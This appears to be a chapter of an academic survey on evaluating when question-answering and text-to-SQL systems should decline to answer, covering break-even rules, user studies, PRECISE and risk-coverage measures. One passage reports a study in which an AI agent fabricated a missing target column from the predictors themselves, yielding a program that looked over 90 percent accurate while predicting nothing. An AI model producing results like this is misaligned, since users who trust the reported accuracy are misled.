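One way to identify refusals is to require a particular word. Luo and colleagues told their models to reply "unanswerable" if the passage did not contain enough information, and counted a reply as a refusal only if it contained that word. This rule takes little effort to apply and is easy to reproduce, but it marks "The passage does not say" as a wrong answer and treats a reply as a refusal even if it uses the word and then guesses. They also released a scorer that looks for eleven patterns of words, but did not use it for their published results. A longer list of keywords catches more phrasings, but it may also count an answer that merely mentions some uncertainty as a refusal.

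Another method is to give the refusal its own field in a structured output. For two of their prompts, Lin and colleagues asked for a field that said whether the question was valid and another that held the SQL, or nothing if the model declined. The two fields did not always agree. The models called 24,568 original questions invalid but still wrote a query for 8,066 of them. The published counts give these rates of refusal for the two prompts together:

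| What counts as a refusal | Original questions | Flawed questions |
|---|---|---|
| The model calls the question invalid | 42.7% | 83.2% |
| The model writes no query | 28.7% | 78.3% |

The models' rate of wrongly refusing the original questions was 14 percentage points higher when measured by the first field than by the second. The better field to use depends on the product. If the software runs any query it receives, the relevant sign of a refusal is a missing query. If it shows users the verdict on their question, they may give up on a good question even though a query exists.

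A missing query does not reliably indicate a refusal when the model can also reply in prose. In the M3 test, human readers found 69 refusals. Another 15 responses gave answers from general knowledge, apparently without relying on a query. A scorer that checked only for a query behind the answer would have counted those 15 as refusals too, for a total of at least 84.

The third method uses a language model to judge each response. Lin and colleagues used two judges, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, and compared them with each other and with two people on a sample of 2,160 responses. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. Kappa between the two judges was 0.97 on whether the model had withheld the query, 0.91 on whether it had noticed a flaw, and 0.86 on whether it had identified the right type of flaw. The judges' agreement with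 the two people followed the same order. Judges of this quality are good enough for counting refusals, but their counts of the reasons for refusal need more checking by hand.

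## When no answer is better than a wrong one

After recognizing a refusal, an evaluator still has to decide what it is worth. That depends on how likely the withheld answer was to be right and how much harm a wrong one would have done, because a system that declines gives up a possible right answer but also avoids a possible wrong one.

### The break-even rule

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, declining earns 0 and a wrong answer loses c points. If an answer has probability p of being right, delivering it earns on average

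p − (1 − p)c.

This is more than the 0 points for declining when p(1 + c) > c, or

p > c / (1 + c).

The right-hand side is the **break-even confidence**. When c = 3, it is 0.75. An answer with an 80 percent chance of being right earns 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 points on average, while one with a 70 percent chance loses 0.2 points.

| Penalty c | Break-even confidence | Score of system A | Score of system B |
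|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 70 | 60 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 45 | 55 |
| 3 | 0.75 | −5 | 45 |
| 9 | 0.90 | −155 | 15 |

In the running example, A has 70 right answers and 25 wrong ones, so it scores 70 − 25c. B scores 60 − 5c. They tie at 57.5 points when c = 0.5, and B wins at any higher penalty. They tie there because a third of the thirty answers that B withheld were right, and one third is the break-even confidence at c = 0.5. Above c = 2.8, A's score is negative, so its users would be better off with no system.

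The engineer C. K. Chow published this kind of rule, which researchers still call Chow's rule, in 1957 for machines that read printed characters and could reject uncertain ones. In *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, Chow (1970) then worked out how the error and rejection rates depend on each other.

*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) uses another form of this rule, with 1 − t points for a right answer, −t for a wrong one and 0 for declining. Answering then earns p − t on average, so a system should answer if p > t. Dividing all three scores by 1 − t gives 1, −t/(1 − t) and 0, which is the first rule with c = t/(1 − t). For example, t = 0.85 gives 0.15 points for a right answer and −0.85 for a wrong one, equivalent to a penalty of about 5.7 under the first rule.

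Both versions give every refusal zero points, but a refusal may be worth more or less than that to the user. Subramani, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *The ACUTE Protocol*, derive a threshold that allows for this. It is the gain from withholding a wrong answer, divided by the sum of that gain and the gain from delivering a right one. If every refusal is worth v points, these gains are c + v and 1 − v, and the rule becomes

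p > (c + v) / (1 + c).

At c = 1, the threshold is 0.50 if a refusal is worth nothing (v = 0). It rises to 0.75 if v is 0.5 because the user can easily find the answer elsewhere, and falls to 0.25 if v is −0.5 because the user has no other way to find it.

### The argument for declining

The case for a cautious system assumes that wrong answers go unnoticed and do more harm than missing ones, that the user has another way to get the answer, and that the system can identify which of its answers are doubtful.

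Each premise can be partly true, and we can use the formula to calculate how much that matters. Suppose an unnoticed wrong answer carries a penalty of 9 points, but users notice two out of every three wrong answers and lose nothing from those. The average penalty is then 3 points, and the break-even confidence drops from 0.90 to 0.75.

### Do people notice wrong answers?

Even people who know SQL often accept wrong answers. In *Natural Language Interfaces for Databases*, Ipeirotis and Zheng (2025) gave 20 people who knew SQL the same 12 questions from BIRD. Ten used a commercial assistant built on GPT-4o, which showed its query for them to check and edit, and ten wrote their queries by hand.

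The people with the assistant handed in 65 wrong answers out of 120. Eleven of these came from one session in which the system kept timing out, but 34 came from queries that ran and returned a plausible result. One question was how many authors are named Adam. Four of the ten people submitted a query that matched "Adam" anywhere in the name, so it also counted authors with the surname Adams and returned 39 instead of 21.

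A wrong submission doesn't prove that the person missed the error. Some people may have had doubts and moved on, since they were paid the same however many answers they got right. But Ipeirotis and Zheng also recorded people thinking aloud, and in the 11 usable recordings satisfaction was a poor guide to accuracy. People using the assistant got the task wrong in 10 of the 23 cases where they made at least one satisfied remark. Confusion was a better guide, as they got 31 percent of tasks right when they voiced confusion and 67 percent when they did not. Only four of the recordings came from people using the assistant, so these percentages are rough.

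People without technical training have a harder time spotting wrong answers, and warning them does not solve the problem. Virk and Liu (2025), in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, showed ten marketing and sales professionals eight AI analyses of a television maker's sales, explained in plain English. Every task carried a note that the AI often makes mistakes, and the three people best at finding them earned a $6 bonus on top of $8. The participants caught none of the flaws consistently, and all ten missed some of the serious ones.

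People could spot many of the flaws without using statistics. In one task, the question was how much sales would rise at the best price between $800 and $1,200, but the AI had tried only $1,000. Five of the ten people noticed. In a second survey, Virk and Liu set out the AI's method in numbered steps, and eight of nine people noticed. When they also listed two alternatives for each step, only four of nine did. The groups are small, but the results suggest that a clear layout can help and that extra technical detail can cancel the benefit.

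*Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma, Koedinger and colleagues, 2026) provides a more serious example. The researchers gave 20 professionals half an hour and an AI agent to build a program that predicts which employees will leave a company. The data did not record who had left, and the instructions pointed this out. Without intervention, the agent made up the missing column from the same figures it then used to predict that column, so the program appeared to be at least 90 percent accurate without predicting anything real. Eleven of the 20 people submitted programs with this flaw. The researchers chose the task because it reliably produces the flaw, so the rate in ordinary work may be much lower. People who trusted the agent more also felt more confident, but their work was no better.

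How people usually check results helps explain these findings. Of the 18 data visualization practitioners studied in *Vibe Analysis* (2026), eight checked language model output by looking for visible errors, five checked a few data points, and only three compared the result with the raw data. Looking for visible errors would not catch Ulm and Riga in the first section's example.

Reading the query is more reliable, but the mistake can be tiny. *Insights into Natural Language Database Query Errors* (2024) found that 58 of 304 wrong queries from a system built on GPT-4 needed only a one-word change to match the reference.

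Better displays can help users find such mistakes. Berant, Deutch and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Queries over Web Tables to Non-Experts*, translated each query back into English and marked the table cells it used, which made the interface more reliable in a user study. Ipeirotis and Zheng also cite a study of SQLucid, an interface that explains a query in plain language, highlights the matching data and lets the user edit the explanation. The 30 participants completed 85 percent of their tasks correctly with SQLucid, compared with 56 and 67 percent with two earlier tools. The first premise is therefore largely true of current practice, though a better interface could make it less true.

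### What a wrong answer costs

There is no general figure for c. Subramani and colleagues suppose a threshold of 0.9 for an AI agent that trades shares and 0.5 for a program that summarizes papers for a student's literature review. Those thresholds correspond to penalties of 9 and 1.

Popescu, Etzioni and Kautz (2003), in *Towards a Theory of Natural Language Interfaces to Databases*, argue that wrong answers also make users lose trust in a system. They compare such a system to a computer mouse that usually responds to a click but occasionally sends the user somewhere random. They suggest that people would react even worse if a system told them a restaurant was open on Sunday and they found it closed. This is plausible, but they did not test it, and the spread of error-prone language models shows that many people will put up with an unreliable tool if it is useful enough.

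Even a small penalty for wrong answers can change which tool scores better. In the study by Ipeirotis and Zheng, people using the assistant produced one right answer for every 912 seconds of work, slightly faster than the 992 seconds for people writing SQL by hand. If each right answer earns a point and each plausible wrong answer loses one, the assistant earns about 1.5 points an hour and handwritten SQL about 2.4. The two tie when the penalty is roughly a quarter of a point, and handwritten SQL leads at any higher penalty. With only ten people in each group, however, the gap in accuracy behind this result could be due to chance.

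But some wrong answers do little harm. Someone choosing a film from a catalogue may lose a minute by opening the wrong page. At c = 0.1, the break-even confidence is only 0.09, so the system should offer almost any answer it finds.

### When the user has no other way

The third premise is true of an analyst who can write the query by hand, although that query may be wrong too. In the same study, people without the assistant got 77 of 120 questions right and submitted 26 plausible wrong answers. At c = 1, they averaged 0.43 points per question, before counting the time it takes to write the queries. If users write the query by hand after a refusal, the threshold for answering rises from 0.50 to 0.71. At c = 3, handwritten SQL scores almost exactly zero, so being able to write it doesn't strengthen the case for declining.

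People who do not know SQL have fewer alternatives when a system declines to answer. Ipeirotis and Zheng cite a test of an earlier natural-language interface, NaLIR, in which people with little knowledge of SQL completed 88 of 98 tasks, compared with 56 when they used a filter-based search tool. A refusal is a bigger problem for them than for an analyst, but they are also less able to check an answer.

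Declining to answer can even do more harm than answering wrongly. Suppose a pharmacist asks which customers bought a medicine that has just been recalled. If the system declines and nobody on duty can write the query, customers may keep taking the medicine. A list with a few extra names would lead only to some needless phone calls. If a refusal does as much harm as a wrong answer, then v = −c and the threshold is zero, so any answer is better than none. But the kind of error matters here too, because the pharmacist could mistake a list that leaves out half the customers for a complete one.

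This example is hypothetical, and none of the user studies above measured what users lose when a system refuses to answer. A study that counts only wrong answers will tend to make refusing look harmless.

### Declining the right questions

The fourth premise is essential, because declining at random does not help. Suppose B had withheld 30 of A's 95 answers at random. It would have lost about 22 right answers and 8 wrong ones, leaving a score of roughly 48 − 17c. That is higher than A's 70 − 25c only when c is above 2.8, but both scores are then negative, so declining every question would be better.

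*Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule also needs accurate probabilities to give the best trade-off between errors and rejections, and proposes a separate threshold for each class of data when the estimates are wrong. A text-to-SQL system that is overconfident about joins might similarly need a higher threshold for questions that require them.

A filter that works on one set of questions may also fail on another. Terven and colleagues trained a program on trivia questions to choose which of a language model's answers to release. On NQ-Open, a benchmark of questions that people typed into a search engine, the program scored below zero, while declining every question would have scored exactly zero. A later section covers how well systems can recognize their own wrong queries.

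### PRECISE, a system that refused to guess

Popescu and colleagues built a system, PRECISE, that answered only questions that met a formal definition and did not estimate probabilities. They proved that it would interpret every such question correctly if certain assumptions held.

They call these questions semantically tractable. PRECISE first drops filler words such as "the" and "on". It then groups the remaining words into tokens, each of which must match one table, column or value in the database. A question is tractable if it meets these conditions:

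- Every word belongs to exactly one token, and no two tokens are the same or match the same part of the database.
- At least one token is a question word, such as "what" or "where".
- Each column name goes with a value from that column, and each table name goes with a column or value from that table. The sentence's grammar must connect the two words.

A question can include a value without naming its column. In "What French restaurants are located downtown?", the word "located" identifies the column for "downtown", but PRECISE has to infer that "French" belongs to the Cuisine column.

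A word can also match more than one column. Suppose the question is "What are the HP jobs on a Unix system?" and the database has a Job table with the columns Description, Platform and Company. HP could be the company that is hiring or the make of computer. PRECISE resolves this by treating the matching as a network flow problem.

The words "what", "HP" and "Unix" stand for values, and each sends one unit of flow into the network. The unit passes through a value that the word could stand for and then through that value's column, which can carry only one unit. It then leaves through one of two exits. The exit for columns that the question names can carry one unit, because "system" is a synonym for Platform. The exit for columns that the question leaves out can carry two.

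| Word | Possible matches | Column in the solution | Exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| what | Description | Description | Column not named |
| HP | Company or Platform | Company | Column not named |
| Unix | Platform | Platform | Named by "system" |

If HP took the Platform column, Unix would have no way through, and only two units would arrive. If HP is the company, all three arrive. A standard algorithm finds the largest possible flow, and PRECISE accepts a match only if every value word gets through. It then checks that the table name fits and that the grammar agrees, and writes the query:

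```sql
SELECT DISTINCT Description FROM Job
WHERE Company = 'HP' AND Platform = 'Unix'
```

Sometimes more than one match works. In "What are the systems analyst jobs in Austin?", "systems analyst" could be one job title, or "systems" could be a field of work and "analyst" the title. If the matches lead to queries that are not equivalent, PRECISE asks the user to choose.

PRECISE is guaranteed to return only valid matches for a tractable question and to find all of them, so it can't overlook an ambiguity. It is also guaranteed to recognize every intractable question, which it asks the user to rephrase. But the proof of this guarantee assumes that the dictionary linking words to the database and the parser that works out the grammar are both correct. If either is wrong, a valid match can still give a wrong answer.

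The guarantee also does not cover what users expect the database to contain. *Replication and Generalization of PRECISE* (Minock and Everling, 2015) gives the example "What are the titles of films directed by George Lucas?" PRECISE can match this question in only one way, but the result will disappoint a user who expects Lucas's student films and does not know that the database omits them.

### What the guarantee cost

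Popescu and colleagues tested PRECISE on several hundred questions for each of three databases. It answered 97 percent of the questions about restaurants, 88 percent of those about jobs and 77.5 percent of those about US geography, and all its queries agreed with the experts'. It also made no mistakes on 70 new questions per database from graduate students. On those questions, the precision of a rival system trained on examples fell by an average of 5.6 percent. That system and Microsoft's English Query both ignored parts of a question that they could not parse, which led to wrong answers.

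PRECISE rejected any question with a word missing from its dictionary. It could not answer "What are some of the neighborhoods of Chicago?" because the dictionary lacked "neighborhood". Popescu and colleagues defend this restriction by arguing that one unknown word can change the meaning of a whole question. Some of the refusals were clearly right, such as when PRECISE was asked for the population density of major cities and the database had densities only for states.

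On the geography questions, PRECISE scores 77.5 points per hundred questions at any penalty. By the break-even rule, a rival that answers every question would need an accuracy of 77.5 percent to match it at c = 0, 88.8 percent at c = 1 and 94.4 percent at c = 3. PRECISE was therefore a strong choice in 2003 for anyone who cared much about errors.

The replication was less favorable. Minock and Everling rebuilt PRECISE from the published descriptions and tested it on 448 of the 880 geography questions. They left out questions with superlatives, averages or negation because the original papers did not explain how PRECISE handled them. Their version returned no wrong queries, but it answered only 162 questions, or 36 percent. At c = 1, a system that answered every question would need to get only 68 percent right to match it.

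| Reason for rejection | Questions |
|---|---|
| No question word | 94 |
| Several different matches | 89 |
| No one-to-one match between the words and the database | 45 |
| A one-to-one match that broke another condition | 41 |
| Unknown word | 17 |

Unknown words caused few of the rejections, partly because Minock and Everling had added words to the dictionary by hand. The automatic method had produced absurd synonyms. The database has a column called lowest_point, for instance, and one dictionary sense of "point" has "state" as a synonym. Simple changes to the rules could probably have reduced the largest group, questions without a question word. The 89 questions with several matches might also have been answered, since the original system would have asked the user to choose.

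This result may also underestimate PRECISE. Minock and Everling talked to Popescu and then built a new version that they say performed much better, although they had not finished testing it. *COVER* (Minock, 2017) later presented a successor that covered 89 percent of the geography questions, compared with 77 percent for the original PRECISE. *PRECISE on ATIS* (Popescu, Armanasu and colleagues, 2004) reports 93.8 percent accuracy on ATIS, a benchmark of questions about air travel. The evidence that PRECISE rarely gave a wrong answer is therefore stronger than the evidence about how many questions it could answer.

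### Asking instead of declining

A system can also ask the user when its confidence is low. Stengel-Eskin and Van Durme (2023), in *Did You Mean...?*, tested this with a language model that turns requests to a digital assistant into short programs. Their system, DidYouMean, runs the program if the model's confidence is high. Otherwise it translates the program back into English and asks the user whether that is what they meant.

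They took 100 programs in which the model had low confidence, 67 of them wrong, and compared four policies. The first runs every program, and the second runs only those with a confidence of at least 0.40. The other two show people the English paraphrase and go ahead only if they accept it. One then runs the original program. The other, called re-parsing, has the model translate the accepted paraphrase into a new program and runs that. The last two columns of the table apply the break-even rule to the published counts.

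| Policy | Coverage | Right | Wrong | Score at c = 0.5 | Score at c = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run everything | 1.00 | 33 | 67 | −0.5 | −34 |
| Confidence threshold | 0.32 | 16 | 16 | 8 | 0 |
| Confirmation, original program | 0.68 | 31 | 37 | 12.5 | −6 |
| Confirmation with re-parsing | 0.68 | 40 | 28 | 26 | 12 |

The threshold cut wrong programs from 67 to 16, but it also rejected 17 of the 33 right ones. Confirmation with re-parsing let through 28 wrong programs and produced 40 right ones, compared with 33 when every program was run. The paraphrase probably helped because it had no typos or odd phrasing and so was easier for the model to translate.

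Re-parsing scores better than the threshold at penalties below 2. At penalties above about 1.4, however, re-parsing scores below zero, so the best policy for these requests is to decline them all. The scores also leave out the effort of answering 100 confirmation questions. At c = 1, asking is worthwhile only if the user's effort is equivalent to less than 0.12 points per question, or about an eighth of the value of a right answer.

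The judges in the experiment accepted 31 of the 33 right programs, but also 37 of the 67 wrong ones, so they caught fewer than half of the errors by reading plain-English paraphrases. Part of the problem was that two programs that did slightly different things could have paraphrases that read the same. The judges were also paid workers reading other people's requests, and real users might do better because they know what they meant.

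Offering a choice of paraphrases did not work well. In a second test, Stengel-Eskin and Van Durme let people pick a paraphrase from a list or rewrite the request. Excluding the seven requests that people rewrote, their choices corrected five wrong programs and made four correct ones wrong. Ipeirotis and Zheng describe a similar problem in an earlier study of tools for repairing SQL, where dialogue with the system often introduced new errors and was the option users liked least.

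A question is worth asking only if the answer is likely to improve the result enough to outweigh the burden of asking. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) presents REVOIR, an assistant that makes this comparison explicitly. It lists what the user might have meant, simulates the likely replies to a question, and asks only if it expects to gain more by asking than by acting at once. In a test with household tasks, REVOIR satisfied 56 to 59 percent of the user's preferences. A model trained to ask questions satisfied 44 percent while asking about five times as many questions as REVOIR, and an assistant that always asked scored about six points lower than REVOIR.

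They also tested REVOIR on ambiguous questions in a setting where the user could easily correct a wrong answer. Asking a clarifying question first was often no better than answering and waiting for a correction. If a question has two equally likely meanings, asking always adds one exchange, while answering immediately adds one only when the system guesses wrong, which is half the time.

That advantage depends on the user recognizing a wrong answer. The users in these experiments were language models that had access to the intended meaning of each question and could object to an answer that did not match it. The shop owner who asks for revenue from customers in Lyon and gets 130 instead of 90 may have no reason to object. For questions like that, the system would do better to ask first whether pending orders count.

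## How error changes as a system answers more questions

Most systems that can decline to answer do so when their confidence is below a threshold. Raising the threshold reduces the number of answers and usually the share that are wrong. System A delivered 95 answers, of which 25 were wrong, and system B delivered 65, of which 5 were wrong. Because B is A with a filter, they can be seen as one system at two settings. A buyer would also want to know the error rate at the settings in between.

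### A predictor and a rule for answering

**Selective prediction** combines a predictor f, which produces an answer to every question, with a selection rule g, which equals 1 if the system delivers the answer and 0 if it declines. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, define the two quantities that describe such a system:

coverage = E[g(x)]

selective risk = E[ℓ(f(x), y) · g(x)] / E[g(x)]

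Here x is a question, y is its right answer, and E is the average over all the questions the system might face. The loss ℓ is usually 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, which makes selective risk the share of delivered answers that are wrong. A's coverage is 0.95 and its selective risk is 26.3 percent, while B's are 0.65 and 7.7 percent. For questions with several right answers, the loss could instead be 1 minus the answer-set F1.

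El-Yaniv and Wiener mainly asked whether a system can reduce its risk to zero and still answer some questions. Suppose one rule in a known family of rules labels every case correctly. The system keeps all the rules that fit its training examples and answers only when they all agree. The correct rule is always among them, so no delivered answer can be wrong. If the family is finite, coverage approaches 100 percent as the number of training examples grows. For some infinite families and some data, a system can reach zero risk only by declining every question. PRECISE also relied on strong assumptions to avoid errors.

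Developers of language models cannot make such assumptions, so they accept some risk and use a confidence score. In *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) have the system answer whenever its score is at or above a threshold. The score only has to rank answers by how likely they are to be right, so it doesn't have to be a true probability.

### A risk-coverage curve from ten answers

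Suppose system C answers ten questions. From most to least confident, its answers are right, right, right, wrong, right, right, wrong, right, wrong and wrong. Each time the threshold is lowered one step, the system delivers one more answer.

| Answers delivered | Latest answer | Wrong so far | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Right | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 2 | Right | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
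| 3 | Right | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 4 | Wrong | 1 | 0.4 | 0.250 |
| 5 | Right | 1 | 0.5 | 0.200 |
| 6 | Right | 1 | 0.6 | 0.167 |
| 7 | Wrong | 2 | 0.7 | 0.286 |
| 8 | Right | 2 | 0.8 | 0.250 |
| 9 | Wrong | 3 | 0.9 | 0.333 |
| 10 | Wrong | 4 | 1.0 | 0.400 |

Plotting the last column against coverage gives the **risk-coverage curve**. It rises overall but dips whenever the next answer is right and an earlier one was wrong.

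*Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers* (Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv, 2018) summarizes the curve in one number by averaging the risk over all the thresholds. This average is the area under the risk-coverage curve, or **AURC**, and lower is better. For system C, the ten risks add up to 1.886, so the AURC is 0.189.

The best possible order would put all six right answers first. The risk would then stay at zero up to a coverage of 0.6 and rise through 1/7, 2/8, 3/9 and 4/10, for an AURC of 0.113. Both lists contain the same ten answers, so the difference of 0.076 comes entirely from the order. Geifman and colleagues call this difference the excess AURC. A better confidence score could remove it, but lowering the remaining 0.113 would require more right answers.

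In a large test, the lowest possible AURC is close to r + (1 − r) ln(1 − r), where r is the risk at full coverage. Geifman and colleagues describe a program that sorts photographs into 100 categories. It was wrong on 29 percent of all photographs, but on about 6 percent of the half it was most confident about. If it had been more confident in every correct label than in any wrong one, it could have labeled 71 percent of all the photographs without an error.

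Excess AURC is less useful for comparing systems of different accuracy. If the confidence score is random, the risk at every coverage equals the system's overall error rate r, so the excess is −(1 − r) ln(1 − r). This is 0.31 for a system with 60 percent accuracy and 0.09 for one with 90 percent, even though both scores are random.

### Choosing one point on the curve

A user works with one threshold at a time, so a single point may be more useful than an average. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) describes two ways to choose that point. The developer can set a minimum coverage and look for the lowest risk, or set a maximum risk and look for the highest coverage. The first suits an office whose staff can handle a limited number of declined questions a day, and the second suits an insurer that has decided how many errors it can tolerate.

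Geifman and El-Yaniv tested image classifiers on ImageNet, a large photograph benchmark. At 60 percent coverage, the risk was 10 percent with one confidence score and more than 20 percent with another. On an easier benchmark, the classifier could label 79 percent of the images when they limited the risk to 1 percent, and 96 percent when they limited it to 5 percent.

The trade-off is similar in question answering. In *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering*, Ortiz (2026) gave Google's older Gemini 2.0 Flash 300 multiple-choice questions about videos. It answered 98.7 percent of them with a risk of 23.6 percent. A higher threshold lowered coverage to 63.7 percent and risk to 9.4 percent. These figures imply that it withheld about 105 more answers, roughly half of them right. When the model saw 6 frames of each video instead of 18, the same threshold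 still gave a risk of about 9 percent, but coverage fell to 53.7 percent. A curve measured on clear inputs can therefore overstate how many questions a system will answer on poor ones.

Ortiz also counts unreadable output as abstention. That gives the right coverage, but it mixes failures with decisions to decline.

### When the measures disagree

Another common measure of the confidence score is **AUROC**, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. System C's six right and four wrong answers form 24 right-wrong pairs, and the right answer has the higher confidence in 20 of them, so its AUROC is 0.833. Random confidence scores would give an AUROC of 0.5 on average.

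Suppose systems D and E also get six out of ten answers right. The table lists their answers from most to least confident, with R for right and W for wrong.

| | System C | System D | System E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of answers | RRRWRRWRWW | WRRRRRRWWW | RRRWWRWWRR |
| AUROC (higher is better) | 0.833 | 0.750 | 0.583 |
| AURC (lower is better) | 0.189 | 0.358 | 0.276 |
| Risk at 70% coverage | 28.6% | 14.3% | 42.9% |
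| Highest coverage with risk at most 15% | 30% | 70% | 30% |
| Highest coverage with risk at most 10% | 30% | 0% | 30% |

C has a higher AUROC than D, but at 70 percent coverage C's risk is twice D's. D's only serious mistake is its most confident answer, and that mistake adds less to its risk as more right answers follow. D is the best of the three for a user who can tolerate a risk of 15 percent, but a user whose limit is 10 percent can't use D, because no threshold gets its risk that low.

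The other measure, **calibration error**, compares stated confidence with accuracy. The usual version groups answers by stated confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. Suppose C's ten answers have stated confidences from 99 percent down to 90 percent in one-point steps. If they all fall in one group, the average confidence is 94.5 percent and the accuracy is 60 percent, so the calibration error is 34.5 points. Another system could state 60 percent for every answer, get six of ten right, and have no calibration error. But its AUROC would be 0.5, because it gives right and wrong answers the same confidence.

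C's problem is easier to fix, since a developer can lower C's stated confidences without changing their order. Calibration still matters for the break-even rule, because the rule compares a stated probability with a fixed number.

In *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself*, Phalod (2026) reports AUROC, AURC, calibration error, risk at two coverage levels and coverage at two risk levels. This is a sensible set because readers can pick the figure that matches their use.

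### Objections to the area measure

AURC gives most weight to wrong answers at the top of the list. D's wrong first answer counts toward the risk at every coverage, and at the lowest coverage it is the only answer. It adds 0.293 to the AURC, while a wrong answer in last place adds 0.010. E therefore has a lower (better) AURC than D, although both have the same accuracy and D puts more pairs in the correct order.

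Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, consider this weight excessive. They propose dividing the wrong answers delivered by all the questions, including the declined ones. This **generalized risk** is 25 percent for A and 5 percent for B. Averaged over all levels of coverage, it gives a measure called AUGRC, which for answers that are either right or wrong equals

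(1 − AUROC) · a · (1 − a) + ½(1 − a)²,

where a is the accuracy at full coverage. Improving either the accuracy or the order always improves the result. C scores 0.12, D 0.14 and E 0.18, so D is now ahead of E.

Traub and colleagues found the same kind of reversal in real data. They compared two ways of getting confidence scores for an image classifier, and AURC rated the one with lower accuracy and worse ranking better. The other had made a few very confident errors on images that were ambiguous or mislabeled. Text-to-SQL benchmarks could easily have this problem too, since so many of their reference queries are faulty. If a system is rightly confident in a correct answer that is marked wrong because the reference is faulty, AURC penalizes it heavily.

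In their main test, Traub and colleagues ranked 13 confidence scores on six image datasets. Switching from AURC to AUGRC changed the top three scores on five of the datasets. This shows that the choice of measure matters, but it doesn't show which measure is better. For someone who plans to deliver only the most confident tenth of the answers, the risk at 10 percent coverage is more informative than either average because it counts errors only among those answers.

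Papers also compute AURC in different ways. Phalod adds a starting point with zero coverage and a risk of 1, and joins the points with straight lines. This gives C an AURC of 0.219 instead of 0.189. The difference would be tiny in a test with a thousand questions, but it is another reason to be careful when comparing figures from different papers.

### Evaluation in language processing

Area measures also mix the quality of the answers with the quality of the confidence scores. *On the Evaluation of Neural Selective Prediction Methods for Natural Language Processing* (Gu and Hopkins, 2023) illustrates this with the area under the precision-recall curve, for which higher is better. One imaginary system gets six of ten answers right and scores 0.863, and another gets nine right and scores 0.865. With random confidence scores, the first would average about 0.64 and the second about 0.91. The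 two areas are therefore almost equal even though the first system's confidence scores are better than random and the second's are worse.

Gu and Hopkins propose refinement, the share of pairs of one right and one wrong answer in which the right answer has the higher confidence. It is 0.71 for the first system and 0.22 for the second. They present it as an alternative to area measures, but it is identical to AUROC, itself an area measure, unless some answers have the same confidence. Their example is a good reason to report AUROC next to an area measure that also reflects accuracy.

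A single test run can also mislead. Gu and Hopkins trained each system ten times on six language tasks, changing only the random starting point, and the results varied considerably. The baseline used the probability of the model's top answer as its confidence. Another method, Monte Carlo dropout, takes more computation because it runs the model many times with random parts switched off and combines the results. It beat the baseline in an estimated 62 to 85 percent of comparisons, so a single run could easily have made the baseline look better.

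*Investigating Selective Prediction Approaches Across Several Tasks* (Varshney, Mishra and Baral, 2022) tested several methods on 17 datasets. None consistently beat the same simple baseline by a considerable margin. Monte Carlo dropout came first at detecting duplicate questions but did poorly at judging whether one sentence follows from another. A new confidence score therefore needs testing on several tasks, with several runs of each.

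### Systems trained to decline

A developer can also train a language model to reply "I don't know." The decision to abstain is then part of the reply, so there is no threshold to adjust. The model's error rate and the share of questions it answers give one point on the graph instead of a curve.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, explain why models trained to abstain are hard to compare. Suppose one model answers 5 percent of the questions and gets 99 percent of those right, while another answers 80 percent and gets 90 percent right. The second gives more right answers but also more wrong ones, which doesn't show which model is better at declining, because the second might also reach 99 percent if it delivered only its most confident 5 percent. Zhang and colleagues therefore compare systems at **matched coverage**,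 which means they set the threshold of an adjustable system so that it answers the same share of questions as the trained model, and then compare the risks.

At a given coverage c, a method can lower risk by answering better or by choosing better which answers to withhold. Zhang and colleagues separate the two effects with the formula

r(c) = r₀/c − G_ans − ((1 − c)/c) · G_dis.

Here r₀ is the starting model's risk when it answers everything. G_ans is the net number of wrong answers corrected, divided by the number of answers delivered. G_dis is the share of declined questions that the starting model would have got wrong. For example, suppose the starting model gets 40 of 100 questions wrong. After training, it answers 50 questions, correcting a net 5 errors, and declines the other 50, of which the starting model would have got 30 wrong. Its risk is 0.8 − 0.1 − 0.6 = 0.1, or 5 wrong answers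 out of 50.

Three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters answered three sets of factual questions from memory. One training method, TruthRL, gives the model 1 point for a right answer, 0 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer. On average, 84.3 percent of the questions that TruthRL's models declined were ones the starting model would have got wrong. The figure was about the same, 84.6 percent, when the starting model instead declined questions on which its confidence score fell below a threshold, with the score measuring how closely several sampled answers agreed in meaning. TruthRL's remaining advantage came from giving better answers.

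Zhang and colleagues then trained the starting models only for accuracy and added a threshold afterward. The confidence score came from a probe, a small program that reads the model's internal state. The table shows the risk averaged over the nine pairs of model and question set. Each row uses the coverage of the method it names, so the rows cannot be compared with each other.

| Method trained to decline | Its own risk | Starting model with threshold | Accuracy-trained model with threshold |
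|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0% | 24.8% | 20.9% |
| TruthRL | 26.9% | 31.5% | 26.0% |
| UCPO | 32.0% | 26.1% | 22.6% |

R-Tuning and UCPO did worse than a threshold on the untrained starting model. The comparison with TruthRL was much closer. Across three versions of TruthRL, the accuracy-trained models had lower risk in 17 of 27 comparisons, and their risk was 1.5 points lower on average. That average advantage comes from Qwen3-8B, where it was about 5 points, while TruthRL was slightly ahead on the other two models.

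The stronger argument for a threshold is that developers can adjust it. When Zhang and colleagues retrained TruthRL with different rewards for declining to answer, coverage varied by less than 5 points in eight of the nine pairs. Adding a threshold to a trained model can only make it answer less often.

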